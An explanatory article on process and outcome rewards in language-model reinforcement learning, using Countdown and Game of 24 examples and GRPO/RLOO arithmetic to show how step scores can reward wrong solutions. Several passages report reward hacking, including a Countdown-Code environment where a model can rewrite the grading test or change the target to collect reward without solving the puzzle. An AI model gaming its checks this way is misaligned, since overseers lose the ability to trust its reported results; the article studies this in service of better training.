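# Process rewards that credit wrong solutions in the training of language models

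## What are process rewards, and why are they used?

A process reward is a score given to the individual steps of a language model's solution during training. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Developers use both kinds to teach language models to reason through mathematics, code and other problems whose answers a computer can check. The two usually agree, since a solution made of good steps tends to reach a correct answer. But a solution can score well on its steps and still finish with a wrong answer, and training may then make the model more likely to write similar solutions.

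### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on their own attempts. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write several complete solutions, with some randomness so that they differ. Each solution is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. A program scores each rollout. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that rollouts scoring above a baseline, commonly the group's average, become more likely and the rest less likely. This stage doesn't require worked solutions for the model to learn from.

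In the simplest version the program compares the final answer with the known one. For a rollout $y$ and a correct answer $a^*$:

$$R_{\text{outcome}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer of } y \text{ equals } a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a careful derivation that goes wrong in its last line earns 0, the same as nonsense that ends in a wrong answer.

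A process reward divides the rollout into $T$ steps, which may be equations, sentences or paragraphs, and adds up a score $r_t$ for each:

$$R_{\text{process}}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Suppose a process reward gives 1 point for each good step, and an outcome reward gives 1 point for a correct final answer. A four-step solution that goes wrong only in its last step gets a process reward of 3 and an outcome reward of 0. A lucky guess after four bad steps gets a process reward of 0 and an outcome reward of 1. A solution can therefore earn a process reward without reaching the correct answer, though developers often add the two rewards together.

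The step scores come from one of three sources. A rule-based checker is a program that tests each step against fixed rules, as in *Rubric as Reward*, where the logic solver Z3 tests the validity of steps in logical arguments. A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a written solution. A general-purpose language model can also act as judge. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the judge works through a checklist and ties each item to the step it concerns.

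*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the output of a PRM as $p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$, a prediction of whether step $x_t$ is correct given the question $q$ and the previous steps $x_{1:t-1}$. This prediction can be wrong, and a model in training can exploit the PRM's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) treats this as a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts PRM predictions with programmed checks, which need no step labels and leave less room for gaming.

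### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two approaches. It used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The outcome-based model was trained further on those of its own solutions that had correct final answers. The process-based model was trained to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Their final-answer error rates were almost the same, at 23.5% for the outcome-based model and 22.3% for the process-based one.

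The two models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-based model's and 11.4% of the process-based model's. These figures are noisy. The first would be 7.9% if both raters had to see the error, and 31.7% if one was enough. In one such solution, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. It correctly found six a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

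Uesato and colleagues also trained a PRM on human step labels and used it to supply the reward. It did no better than a reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Final-answer error was 12.9% with the PRM and 12.7% with the outcome-trained model, and the rates of faulty reasoning were 3.8% and 3.4%. The outcome-trained model's predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). The researchers suspected that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, and warned that this might not hold in other domains.

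Their annotators had to mark the first "major mistake", which could be a step that stated something false or one that put the correct solution out of reach unless the solver undid it. A step can be true and correctly computed but still lead away from every solution, and a score that tests only for truth will credit it.

OpenAI followed in May 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, on the harder problems of the MATH dataset. They trained one reward model on step labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many sampled solutions to each problem. The step-trained model's picks were correct on 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, well ahead of the outcome-trained model's. The gap widened as the number of sampled solutions grew, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*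 (2023). The team also released its 800,000 human step labels as PRM800K.

This seems to conflict with DeepMind's near tie, but DeepMind's PRM was trained on only 9,856 step labels, and on easier problems. The more important limit is that OpenAI only tested choosing among finished solutions. A PRM that ranks a fixed model's solutions well may do worse as a training reward, once the model starts adapting to it.

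### The safety argument

OpenAI also argued that process supervision is safer because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans", whereas an outcome reward may reinforce a bad process that happens to give good results and is harder to scrutinise. Safety methods often reduce performance, an effect known as an alignment tax. In mathematics, however, OpenAI found that process supervision, the method it considered safer, also performed better. It did not know how far this result would apply beyond mathematics.

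Uesato and colleagues made a related argument about tampering, in which a system corrupts the feedback it learns from. Suppose an assistant's reward is the total satisfaction its users report. The assistant could raise that total by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, a later shift in their preferences does not change the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not favour the nudge.

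The same researchers named several limits to this argument. People have to understand a task well enough to judge its steps, which is hard for tasks like computer chip layout. The written steps also may not match the computation inside the model. Endorsing each step separately is also weaker than endorsing the solution, since a reader can agree with every line of a derivation and still see that it won't reach the answer.

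### Two faults of outcome rewards

Much recent work on step scores starts from more practical problems. One is that outcome rewards are sparse. A long solution gets a single number, which doesn't show which steps helped, and when every rollout in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward, so comparing them provides no training signal.

Xie and colleagues measured how often an outcome reward, which gives a whole solution a single score, misjudges the individual steps. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and judged each step separately. An outcome reward would reinforce the 18.2% of steps that were wrong in solutions with correct answers, and penalise the 49.9% of steps that were correct in solutions with wrong answers. The counts include 18 solutions, of the 609 with wrong answers, in which the judging found no wrong step.

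The 49.9% figure is probably the best single argument for process rewards. It also leads to a problem, because a reward that protects the correct steps of a wrong solution has to credit parts of that solution.

The other complaint is that outcome rewards reinforce right answers reached by unsound reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, after training on an outcome reward of 1 or 0. Human annotators sorted its unsound solutions with correct answers into six types. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was valid, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. Others were generalising from a few cases, relying on unproven assumptions, making errors that happen not to affect the answer, and numerical coincidence, as when someone "simplifies" 16/64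 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In the type that gave the paper its title, the solution goes through disconnected or invalid steps and then abruptly states the correct result.

To find out where these miracle steps came from, the researchers made the model answer without written reasoning. The correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems on which it had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. They think the model had memorised some answers before this training began, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. Larger models also produced unsound solutions. On 32 questions chosen because the small model had reached correct answers only through unsound solutions, the rate of unsound solutions ranged from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini, both from 2025.

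The size of the effect depends on how one counts success. A standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions to a problem is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a model that is right one time in twenty has a pass@64 of about 96%. A high pass@k can therefore rest on rare successes, and some of those may be flukes. Mang and colleagues computed pass@k in the usual way and again counting only solutions whose reasoning also held up. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the outcome-trained model's verified pass@1024 was 26.7%, which was 31.2 points below the usual figure.

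They then trained the same base model with a reward for the quality of its reasoning. Verified pass@1024 rose to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 across their tests. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to longer and more detailed derivations. This is good evidence that rewarding the reasoning can help, but weaker evidence for adding up step scores, because their reward model gave each whole solution one mark from 0 to 10 against a checklist written for that problem. The same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the checklists, supplied the example marks and judged the final results, although a manual check found no bias towards the newly trained model's solutions.

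### Countdown and the Game of 24

In ordinary mathematics, someone has to judge whether a step is good. Uesato and colleagues paid human annotators to do this because they had no program that could do it reliably. Two arithmetic puzzles don't require this human judgment.

In the Game of 24, which began as a card game, the player gets four numbers and must make 24 from them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, which made the game a common test for language models, split a solution into three steps and listed the numbers left after each. From 4, 9, 10 and 13:

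- 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4, 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4, 6
- 4 × 6 = 24

Countdown is named after a British television show. *LLM-First Search* (2025) describes it as a generalisation of the Game of 24 in which both the target and the number of starting numbers can vary. In an example from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), the starting numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, the target is 32, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

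The rules differ between experiments. The prompt in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) requires the player to use every number exactly once. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) lets the player leave numbers unused, but bans fractions and negative numbers as intermediate results. With the numbers 5, 3 and 2 and a target of 15, 5 × 3 = 15 solves the puzzle in one step if numbers may stay unused. If the player must use all three, the puzzle has no solution, so the same multiplication doesn't help.

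Even a reward based almost entirely on the outcome can give some credit to wrong solutions. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a common scoring scheme for Countdown that gives 1 for a correct response, 0.1 for an incorrect response in the proper format, and 0 for anything else.

Countdown puzzles need little mathematical knowledge, so a model's failures mostly reflect how it searches. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) describes the puzzles as hard to solve but trivial to check. It also reports that reinforcement learning made a model that wrote solutions directly, without backtracking, more likely to solve a puzzle in a single attempt (pass@1) but less likely to solve it when given many (pass@k for large k).

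The puzzles are useful here because a program can check each step for two separate properties, local validity and reachability. A step is locally valid if it uses only numbers that are still available and its arithmetic is right. Reachability means that a correct answer can still be reached from the numbers that remain. A state that fails the reachability check is a dead end, and the solver must go back to an earlier state to solve the puzzle.

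Checking reachability takes only a small search. Each operation replaces two numbers with one, so a puzzle with $K$ numbers takes at most $K-1$ steps, as *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes. With four numbers, there are six pairs to choose from at the first step, three at the second and one at the third, with four possible operations each time. That gives 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths, the figure Qin and colleagues report, or a few thousand counting both orders of subtraction and division. A computer can try them all in a moment and determine for certain whether a given step has left any way to win.

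## How can a wrong solution earn good step scores in Countdown and the Game of 24?

A step score in these puzzles can measure local validity, reachability, how close the numbers are to the target, or whether the final expression obeys the rules. A program can calculate all four with little compute, but a solution can do well on any of them and still fail the outcome check.

In this example, the player must make 24 from 2, 3, 7 and 8, using each number exactly once. Intermediate results may be fractions. One solution is (7 − 3) × (8 − 2), which the table compares with three wrong solutions. "Distance" is the gap between 24 and the nearest number the player still has. An expression is legal if it contains each of the four given numbers exactly once, whatever its value.

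| Steps | Final answer | Valid steps | Distance after each step | 24 still reachable after each step? | Legal expression? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 3 = 24; 7 − 2 = 5; 24 − 5 = 19 | 8 × 3 − (7 − 2) | 3 of 3 | 0, 0, 5 | no, no, no | yes | no |
| 8 − 2 = 6; 6 × 3 = 18; 18 + 7 = 25 | (8 − 2) × 3 + 7 | 3 of 3 | 17, 6, 1 | yes, no, no | yes | no |
| 8 − 2 = 6; 7 − 3 = 4; 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 × 6 | 3 of 3 | 17, 18, 0 | yes, yes, yes | no | no |
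| 8 − 2 = 6; 7 − 3 = 4; 4 × 6 = 24 | (7 − 3) × (8 − 2) | 3 of 3 | 17, 18, 0 | yes, yes, yes | yes | yes |

Every row gets full marks for local validity. The last two rows have identical steps, so a score based only on the steps cannot distinguish them.

### A correct step into a dead end

The solution in the top row opens with 8 × 3 = 24, which is locally valid and leaves 2, 7 and 24. The player must then combine two of these numbers and combine the result with the third. There are few enough ways to do this to list them all, counting subtraction and division in both orders.

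| Combine first | Possible results | Number left over | Results that would make 24 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | 9, 5, −5, 14, 7/2, 2/7 | 24 | 0, 1, 48, 576 |
| 2 and 24 | 26, 22, −22, 48, 12, 1/12 | 7 | 17, −17, 31, 168, 24/7, 7/24 |
| 7 and 24 | 31, 17, −17, 168, 24/7, 7/24 | 2 | 22, −22, 26, 48, 12, 1/12 |

No row contains a possible result that matches a result the player needs, so the player cannot make 24. The closest a player can get using only whole numbers is 19 or 29.

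Reaching the target early can still lead to a correct solution. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting* (Ni, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives a solved example with the numbers 2, 9, 10 and 12. The first step is 12 × 2 = 24, which leaves 9 and 10. Then 10 − 9 = 1, and 24 × 1 = 24. Like 8 × 3 = 24, the first step reaches the target early, but it leads to a solution because the two unused numbers can make 1. A checker given only the step can't detect this difference.

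Every complete path through the 2, 3, 7, 8 puzzle consists of three valid steps, so a reward for local validity gives every path the same total. Such a reward can help a weak model that makes arithmetic errors or loses track of its numbers, but it can't help the model choose which numbers to combine. The step 8 × 3 = 24 is a major mistake by the standard that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators, because no solution is possible after it.

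A solver can recover from a dead end if it is able to go back. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) built ChainSearch, a version of Countdown in which a written solution can include explicit moves back to an earlier state. They label each state by whether the target can be reached from it without going back, and separately label the whole solution by whether its final expression is correct. A solution can therefore pass through several dead ends and still be right.

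Backtracking from a state is also poor evidence that it was a dead end. In one ChainSearch example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. The search tries 6 × 75 = 450, then abandons that state and starts again, although 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) equals 425. To know whether a state is a dead end, one has to work out what can be reached from it.

### When numbers may stay unused

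With the numbers 8, 3, 2 and 7, starting with 8 × 3 = 24 makes the puzzle unsolvable if the player must use every number. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* lets the player leave numbers unused, so the same step is a complete solution. ChainSearch has the same rule, and its example search reaches 425 by 10 × 50 − 75, with 3, 6 and 10 left over.

Ni and colleagues follow the stricter rule. One of their prompts, which shows a language model how to judge finished answers, includes a puzzle with the numbers 45, 13, 11 and 70 and the target 94. The proposed answer is 13 + 11 + 70 = 94. The sum is right, but it leaves out 45, so the prompt marks the answer "impossible".

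A reachability score is therefore reliable only if it follows the same rules as the outcome check. If the outcome check requires every number but the steps are scored by a solver written for the looser rule, the solver will count 2, 7, 24 as already solved, and the outcome check will reject any answer that stops there. Fractions can cause a similar mismatch. The step 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3 keeps the puzzle solvable, since 8/3 × (2 + 7) = 24, but the ban on fractions in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* would rule it out.

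### Closeness to the target

The target is a number, and so is everything the player makes on the way to it. This makes it tempting to give partial credit for getting near. For a target $g$ and a set of remaining numbers $S$, the distance in the first table is

$$d(S) = \min_{n \in S} |g - n|$$

On this measure, 8 × 3 = 24 is a perfect first step, with a distance of 0. The correct solution starts with 8 − 2 = 6, which leaves 3, 6 and 7 at a distance of 17. That is slightly worse than the starting position, where the 8 was 16 away. The measure misranks other first steps in the same way.

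| First step | Numbers left | Distance | Can the player still make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 3 = 24 | 2, 7, 24 | 0 | No |
| 8 + 3 = 11 | 2, 7, 11 | 13 | No |
| 8 − 2 = 6 | 3, 6, 7 | 17 | Yes: (7 − 3) × 6 |
| 8 − 3 = 5 | 2, 5, 7 | 17 | Yes: 2 × (5 + 7) |
| 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3 | 2, 7, 8/3 | 17 | Yes: 8/3 × (2 + 7) |

Both dead ends score better than all three steps that can still win. These examples are hand-picked, and in other puzzles the nearer state will sometimes be better. But a model that learned to prefer small distances here would learn to choose dead ends.

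The damage depends on how the developer turns distance into reward. Suppose each step earns $1/(1+d)$, so that landing on the target is worth 1 and being far away is worth almost nothing. The wrong solution that opens with 8 × 3 = 24 has distances of 0, 0 and 5, and earns

$$1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 2.17$$

The correct solution has distances of 17, 18 and 0, and earns

$$\tfrac{1}{18} + \tfrac{1}{19} + 1 \approx 1.11$$

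The wrong solution earns almost twice as much reward. A developer could instead reward each step by the amount it reduces the distance and penalize it by the amount of any increase. The intermediate gains and losses then cancel, so the total depends only on the starting and final distances. The correct solution now earns more in total, 16 − 0 = 16 against 16 − 5 = 11 for the wrong one. The individual steps are still ranked incorrectly, though, because the fatal first step earns 16 and the good one earns −1.

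Distance to the target works as a step score in some tasks. *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai et al., 2024) includes a task called NumberLine, in which the model moves a number towards a target by adding or subtracting 1. The model loses 1 point for any move that doesn't bring the number closer. The distance equals the number of moves remaining, so a move that shortens it is always progress. In the Game of 24, however, a single multiplication can turn 4 and 6 into 24, so distance is a poor guide to how many steps remain or whether 24 can still be reached.

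A language model acting as judge can also rate a state by how close its numbers seem to the target. To guide a search through Countdown states, Ni and colleagues asked a model to rate whether the remaining numbers could reach the target, with the options "sure", "likely" and "impossible". One worked example in the prompt has 15, 16 and 16 left and a target of 43. Its two trial combinations give 47 and 16, and its rating is "likely" because the "numbers are within a reasonable range". But no combination of 15, 16 and 16 makes 43. Combining 16 and 16 first gives 32, 0, 256 or 1, none of which reaches 43 with the remaining 15, and combining 15 and 16 first does no better with the remaining 16.

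The search converts these ratings to scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.0001, so a dead end with plausible-looking numbers gets a thousand times the score of one that the model recognises as impossible. Ni and colleagues used the scores to decide which states to explore, not as a training reward. But the example teaches the judge to rate such dead ends too highly, and the judge would make the same mistake if it were reused to score steps in training.

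Numerical distance from 24 is also a poor measure of how close a final answer is to being correct. The second wrong solution in the first table ends at 25 and misses by 1. The expression (7 − 3) × (8 + 2) equals 40 and misses by 16, but changing its plus sign to a minus gives 24.

### The right steps with the wrong answer line

In the third wrong solution, the model makes 6 from 8 and 2, makes 4 from 7 and 3, and multiplies the results to get 24. These steps are valid, but the model then writes its final answer as 4 × 6. That answer is wrong because the task asks for an expression in the original numbers, which are 8, 2, 7 and 3.

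*Right in the Right Way* (2026) includes code for an outcome check that rejects expressions that equal 24 but use the wrong numbers. The program first extracts every number from the expression, sorts them and compares the list with the numbers in the puzzle. If the puzzle gives 2, 3, 7 and 8, it would reject 4 × 6 before doing any arithmetic. If the lists match, it checks that the expression contains only permitted symbols and then computes its value.

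The checker is this strict because, if it looked only at the value, a model could write 24 and get the full reward. But this also means that a solution can have a perfect reachability score and still be marked wrong. Here, 24 was still reachable after each of the three steps, and the last step produced it. The only error is in the final line, where the model should have replaced 6 with (8 − 2) and 4 with (7 − 3).

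The usual format for these solutions may make this mistake easier. In the examples that Ni and colleagues use, each step ends with a list of the numbers left, such as "left: 4 6". The list makes it easy to check whether each step is valid on its own, but it doesn't show where each number came from, so the model has to look back through its earlier steps to rebuild the full expression. Their checker for the Game of 24 tests both the intermediate steps and the final answer, so a solution that ended with 4 × 6 would fail.

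Of the three wrong solutions in the first table, this one most deserves step credit, because its steps are those of a correct solution. If training discourages every step because of the last line, the model loses correct reasoning. But rewarding the steps and ignoring the last line does little to teach the model to write the answer properly.

### Credit for format alone

Some rewards ignore the steps and give a small score for the form of the answer. *Informed Masking* (2026) gives 1 point for a Countdown expression that reaches the target, 0.1 for one that uses the numbers correctly but misses the target, and 0 for anything else. *Back on Track* (2026) uses the same amounts and explains the 0.1 as "encouraging the use of correct operands".

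Other versions ask for less. The 0.1 in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* requires only the proper format, and Countdown code published by PyTorch, the machine-learning library, pays a format reward whenever an answer is present but wrong. By contrast, *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a plain 1 or 0. The same answer can therefore earn different amounts:

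| Final answer for 2, 3, 7, 8 | 0.1 for using the right numbers | 0.1 for any well-formed answer | No format credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7 − 3) × (8 − 2) = 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 3 + 7 + 8 = 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 8 × 3 = 24 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The answer in the second row requires no search. A model that adds up the numbers it receives will score 0.1 on almost every puzzle. Under the stricter scheme, this sum scores higher than 4 × 6, even though 4 × 6 comes at the end of a successful search.

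A correct answer still earns ten times as much as a well-formed wrong one, so a model that can solve the puzzle gains nothing by giving a wrong answer instead. The credit matters more when the model can rarely solve the puzzle. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 1.3% of the four-number puzzles in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models*. At that rate, correct answers earn an average of 0.013 points per attempt, while wrong answers would earn about 0.099 if all of them were well formed, more than seven times as much. At the 51.1% that the model reached after ordinary training, correct answers would earn 0.511 and wrong ones at most 0.049. Format credit therefore makes up most of the available reward at the start, when the model most needs to learn how to search, and its share shrinks as the model improves.

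Penalties for illegal moves can also give a wrong solution good step scores. Zhai and colleagues built Points24, a version of the Game of 24 in which a model sees pictures of four cards and writes a formula one symbol at a time. A legal move earns 0 and an illegal one loses 1 point. When the model ends its formula, it earns 10 points if the value is 24 and loses 1 point otherwise. A legal formula with the wrong value therefore scores −1 in total, far better than a series of illegal moves.

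In their results, the system with the best average score, −1.12, never made 24. The system that made 24 most often, on 2.6% of hands, averaged −13.52. Most of that loss must have come from illegal moves, since a wrong formula loses only one point. These success rates are too low to rank the systems by skill, but they do show that a better score needn't mean more solved hands.

*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in the same game. When a vision-language model scored the agent's outputs during training, the average score rose somewhat but the success rate did not. The paper attributes this to the limited information in a numerical score alone and to large models' tendency to hack rewards.

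### Puzzles with no solution

If the numbers are 1, 1, 1 and 1, nobody can make 24. The largest value that four 1s can give is 4. A model can still write a tidy solution:

- 1 + 1 = 2, leaving 1, 1, 2
- 2 + 1 = 3, leaving 1, 3
- 3 + 1 = 4, leaving 4

Every step is locally valid, and each brings the nearest number closer to the target, from a distance of 23 at the start to 22, 21 and finally 20. The final expression is also legal, so local validity, closeness and format credit would all reward this solution. Yet the model made no mistake along the way, because no choice of steps could have reached the target. Only a reachability score correctly gives every step 0, and even then the model can learn nothing from the puzzle.

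Many datasets avoid the problem. Ni and colleagues guarantee that each of their puzzles has a solution, and that each Countdown puzzle has at least one that uses only whole numbers at every step. Hands in Points24 aren't guaranteed to be solvable. The default rules count jacks, queens and kings as 10, so a hand of 10, jack, queen and king is four 10s, which can't make 24 either. EZPoints, an easier two-card game from the same researchers, has a target of 12 and always deals a solvable hand.

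In Points24, the best a model can do with an unsolvable hand is to avoid penalties. Wei and colleagues therefore end a training attempt as soon as 24 is out of reach, whether because the cards can't make it or because the model's earlier choices have ruled it out. This depends on a helper that can recognise such attempts. They used GPT-4o with access to a program that searches for solutions. When they removed the program, the model that GPT-4o guided stopped improving.

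### Mistaken scores and misread ones

Some of these scores are wrong. The rating of "likely" for 15, 16 and 16 is a false prediction, and a solver that treats 2, 7, 24 as solved applies the wrong rules. A developer can fix such errors by improving the scorer, for instance by replacing the judge's guess with a full search or matching the solver's rules to those of the outcome check.

Most of the others are accurate. Eight times three is 24, the sum 2 + 3 + 7 + 8 uses the right numbers, and 1 + 1 is 2. The mistake is treating these facts as progress towards a solution, and a more accurate checker would still reward them. Similarly, 24 is at distance 0 from the target, and the distance is misleading only when someone uses it to estimate the chance of success. The 4 × 6 answer is different because its steps were correct and made real progress, and the failure came afterwards.

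In *Countdown-Code*, an environment by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), the final check itself fails because the model can rewrite the test that grades its expression, or change the target, and get the reward without solving the puzzle. Protecting the test would solve that problem, but it would not stop a reward from crediting the step 8 × 3 = 24 in a wrong solution.

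## How does training turn step credit into a push towards wrong solutions?

A rollout's advantage measures how far its reward is above or below its group's baseline. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, regardless of whether its answer is correct. Step credit can therefore push a model towards a wrong solution by raising that solution's reward above the baseline.

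### Two formulas for the advantage

One common method is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models. Its baseline for each rollout is the mean reward of the others. For $n$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

The other is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the mean $\bar r$ of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

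$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Some implementations divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when computing the standard deviation. This makes the advantages slightly smaller but doesn't change their signs or order.

The difference in baselines matters little. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the RLOO advantage is $r_i - \bar r$ multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, so both methods rank the rollouts identically and agree on the sign of every advantage. Apart from this constant factor, they differ only in the division by $\sigma$. Under both methods, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so if the rewards differ at all, at least one rollout must get a positive advantage, even when every answer is wrong.

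### Groups with no correct answer

With an outcome reward alone, every advantage in an all-wrong group is 0. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). Step credit gives the wrong solutions different rewards, so their advantages are no longer all 0.

All-wrong groups are common early in training. Qwen3-4B started with a 1.3% success rate in Countdown. If every attempt had that chance of success, about 90% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer ($0.987^8 \approx 0.90$). The true share would be higher, because puzzles vary in difficulty and the successes cluster on the easy ones.

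A group of four wrong solutions might earn rewards of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, all from step credit, with a mean of 0.225 and a standard deviation of about 0.109. The table also shows what happens if the step bonuses are ten times smaller.

| Rollout | Reward | RLOO | GRPO | Reward, bonuses ÷ 10 | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | +0.23 | +1.61 | 0.04 | +0.023 | +1.61 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.03 | −0.23 | 0.02 | −0.003 | −0.23 |
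| C | 0.2 | −0.03 | −0.23 | 0.02 | −0.003 | −0.23 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.17 | −1.15 | 0.01 | −0.017 | −1.15 |

A developer might give step credit a small weight so that it can't outweigh the outcome reward. In a group where every solution is wrong, this protects the model under RLOO, because the advantages shrink with the bonuses. It doesn't protect the model under GRPO, where the advantages stay the same because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the differences it divides.

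*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for groups whose answers all agree. The cancellation is not quite exact, because implementations add a tiny constant, here $10^{-6}$, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In the group of four, that constant would halve the advantages only if the bonuses were about 100,000 times smaller.

*CONCUR* (2026) gives a starker example, in which eight rollouts are all correct and seven have the same auxiliary score. The eighth scores slightly lower and gets an advantage of about −2.47, however small the gap. By the same arithmetic, if all eight were wrong and one had slightly better steps, that one would get about +2.47, the same advantage an outcome reward would give a single correct rollout among seven wrong ones.

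If the step scores come from a PRM, such small gaps may be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division by $\sigma$ improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, though the tasks had no checkable answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already proposed dropping it because the division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

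RLOO's protection is also limited because widely used optimisers such as AdamW rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients. If nearly every group is all-wrong, this rescaling can restore much of the scale that the small weight removed. The weight protects best when enough groups contain correct answers for the outcome reward to dominate the updates.

Whether the push does harm depends on what the step score measured. Suppose the four rollouts try to make 24 from 2, 3, 7 and 8, and the step score rewards closeness to 24. Rollout A opens with 8 × 3 = 24, which is a dead end, and D opens with 8 − 2 = 6, which can lead to 6 × (7 − 3) = 24. The update makes A's opening more likely and D's less likely. It can't directly make a correct solution more likely, since the group has none. But if A had instead taken all the right steps and only failed by writing 4 × 6 as its answer, the same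 advantages would push the model towards a correct solution.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a model that was asked to maximise $\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$ over positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4 \approx 0.81$. Its argument was orderly, and its PRM-based score was 0.736, compared with an average of 0.643 for the wrong solutions in the group. If every solution in the group were wrong, that gap would give this one a positive advantage.

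### Groups with a correct answer

If a group of eight rollouts has one correct rollout that earns 1.0, one wrong rollout that earns 0.4 and six wrong rollouts that earn 0.1 each, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Rollout | GRPO, outcome reward only | Reward with step credit | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.65 | 1.0 | +0.86 | +2.5 |
| Wrong, well-scored steps | −0.38 | 0.4 | +0.17 | +0.5 |
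| Each of six other wrong ones | −0.38 | 0.1 | −0.17 | −0.5 |

The correct rollout still gets the largest push, but training now also reinforces a wrong one. This can't happen with an outcome reward of 1 or 0, because a wrong rollout's reward of 0 can't exceed the group's mean.

The same guarantee applies to individual steps. In *GRPO Is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan (2025) proved that when several rollouts begin with identical text, GRPO in effect rewards that shared opening with the average of their outcomes. In Sullivan's training run with groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared opening. If the model never backtracks, every rollout that opens with 8 × 3 = 24 is wrong, so the average is 0 and the opening can't get a positive advantage unless training adds step credit.

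Outcome rewards can still reinforce unsound reasoning. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that correct reasoning gets a positive advantage on average if it leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. The proof also assumes large groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

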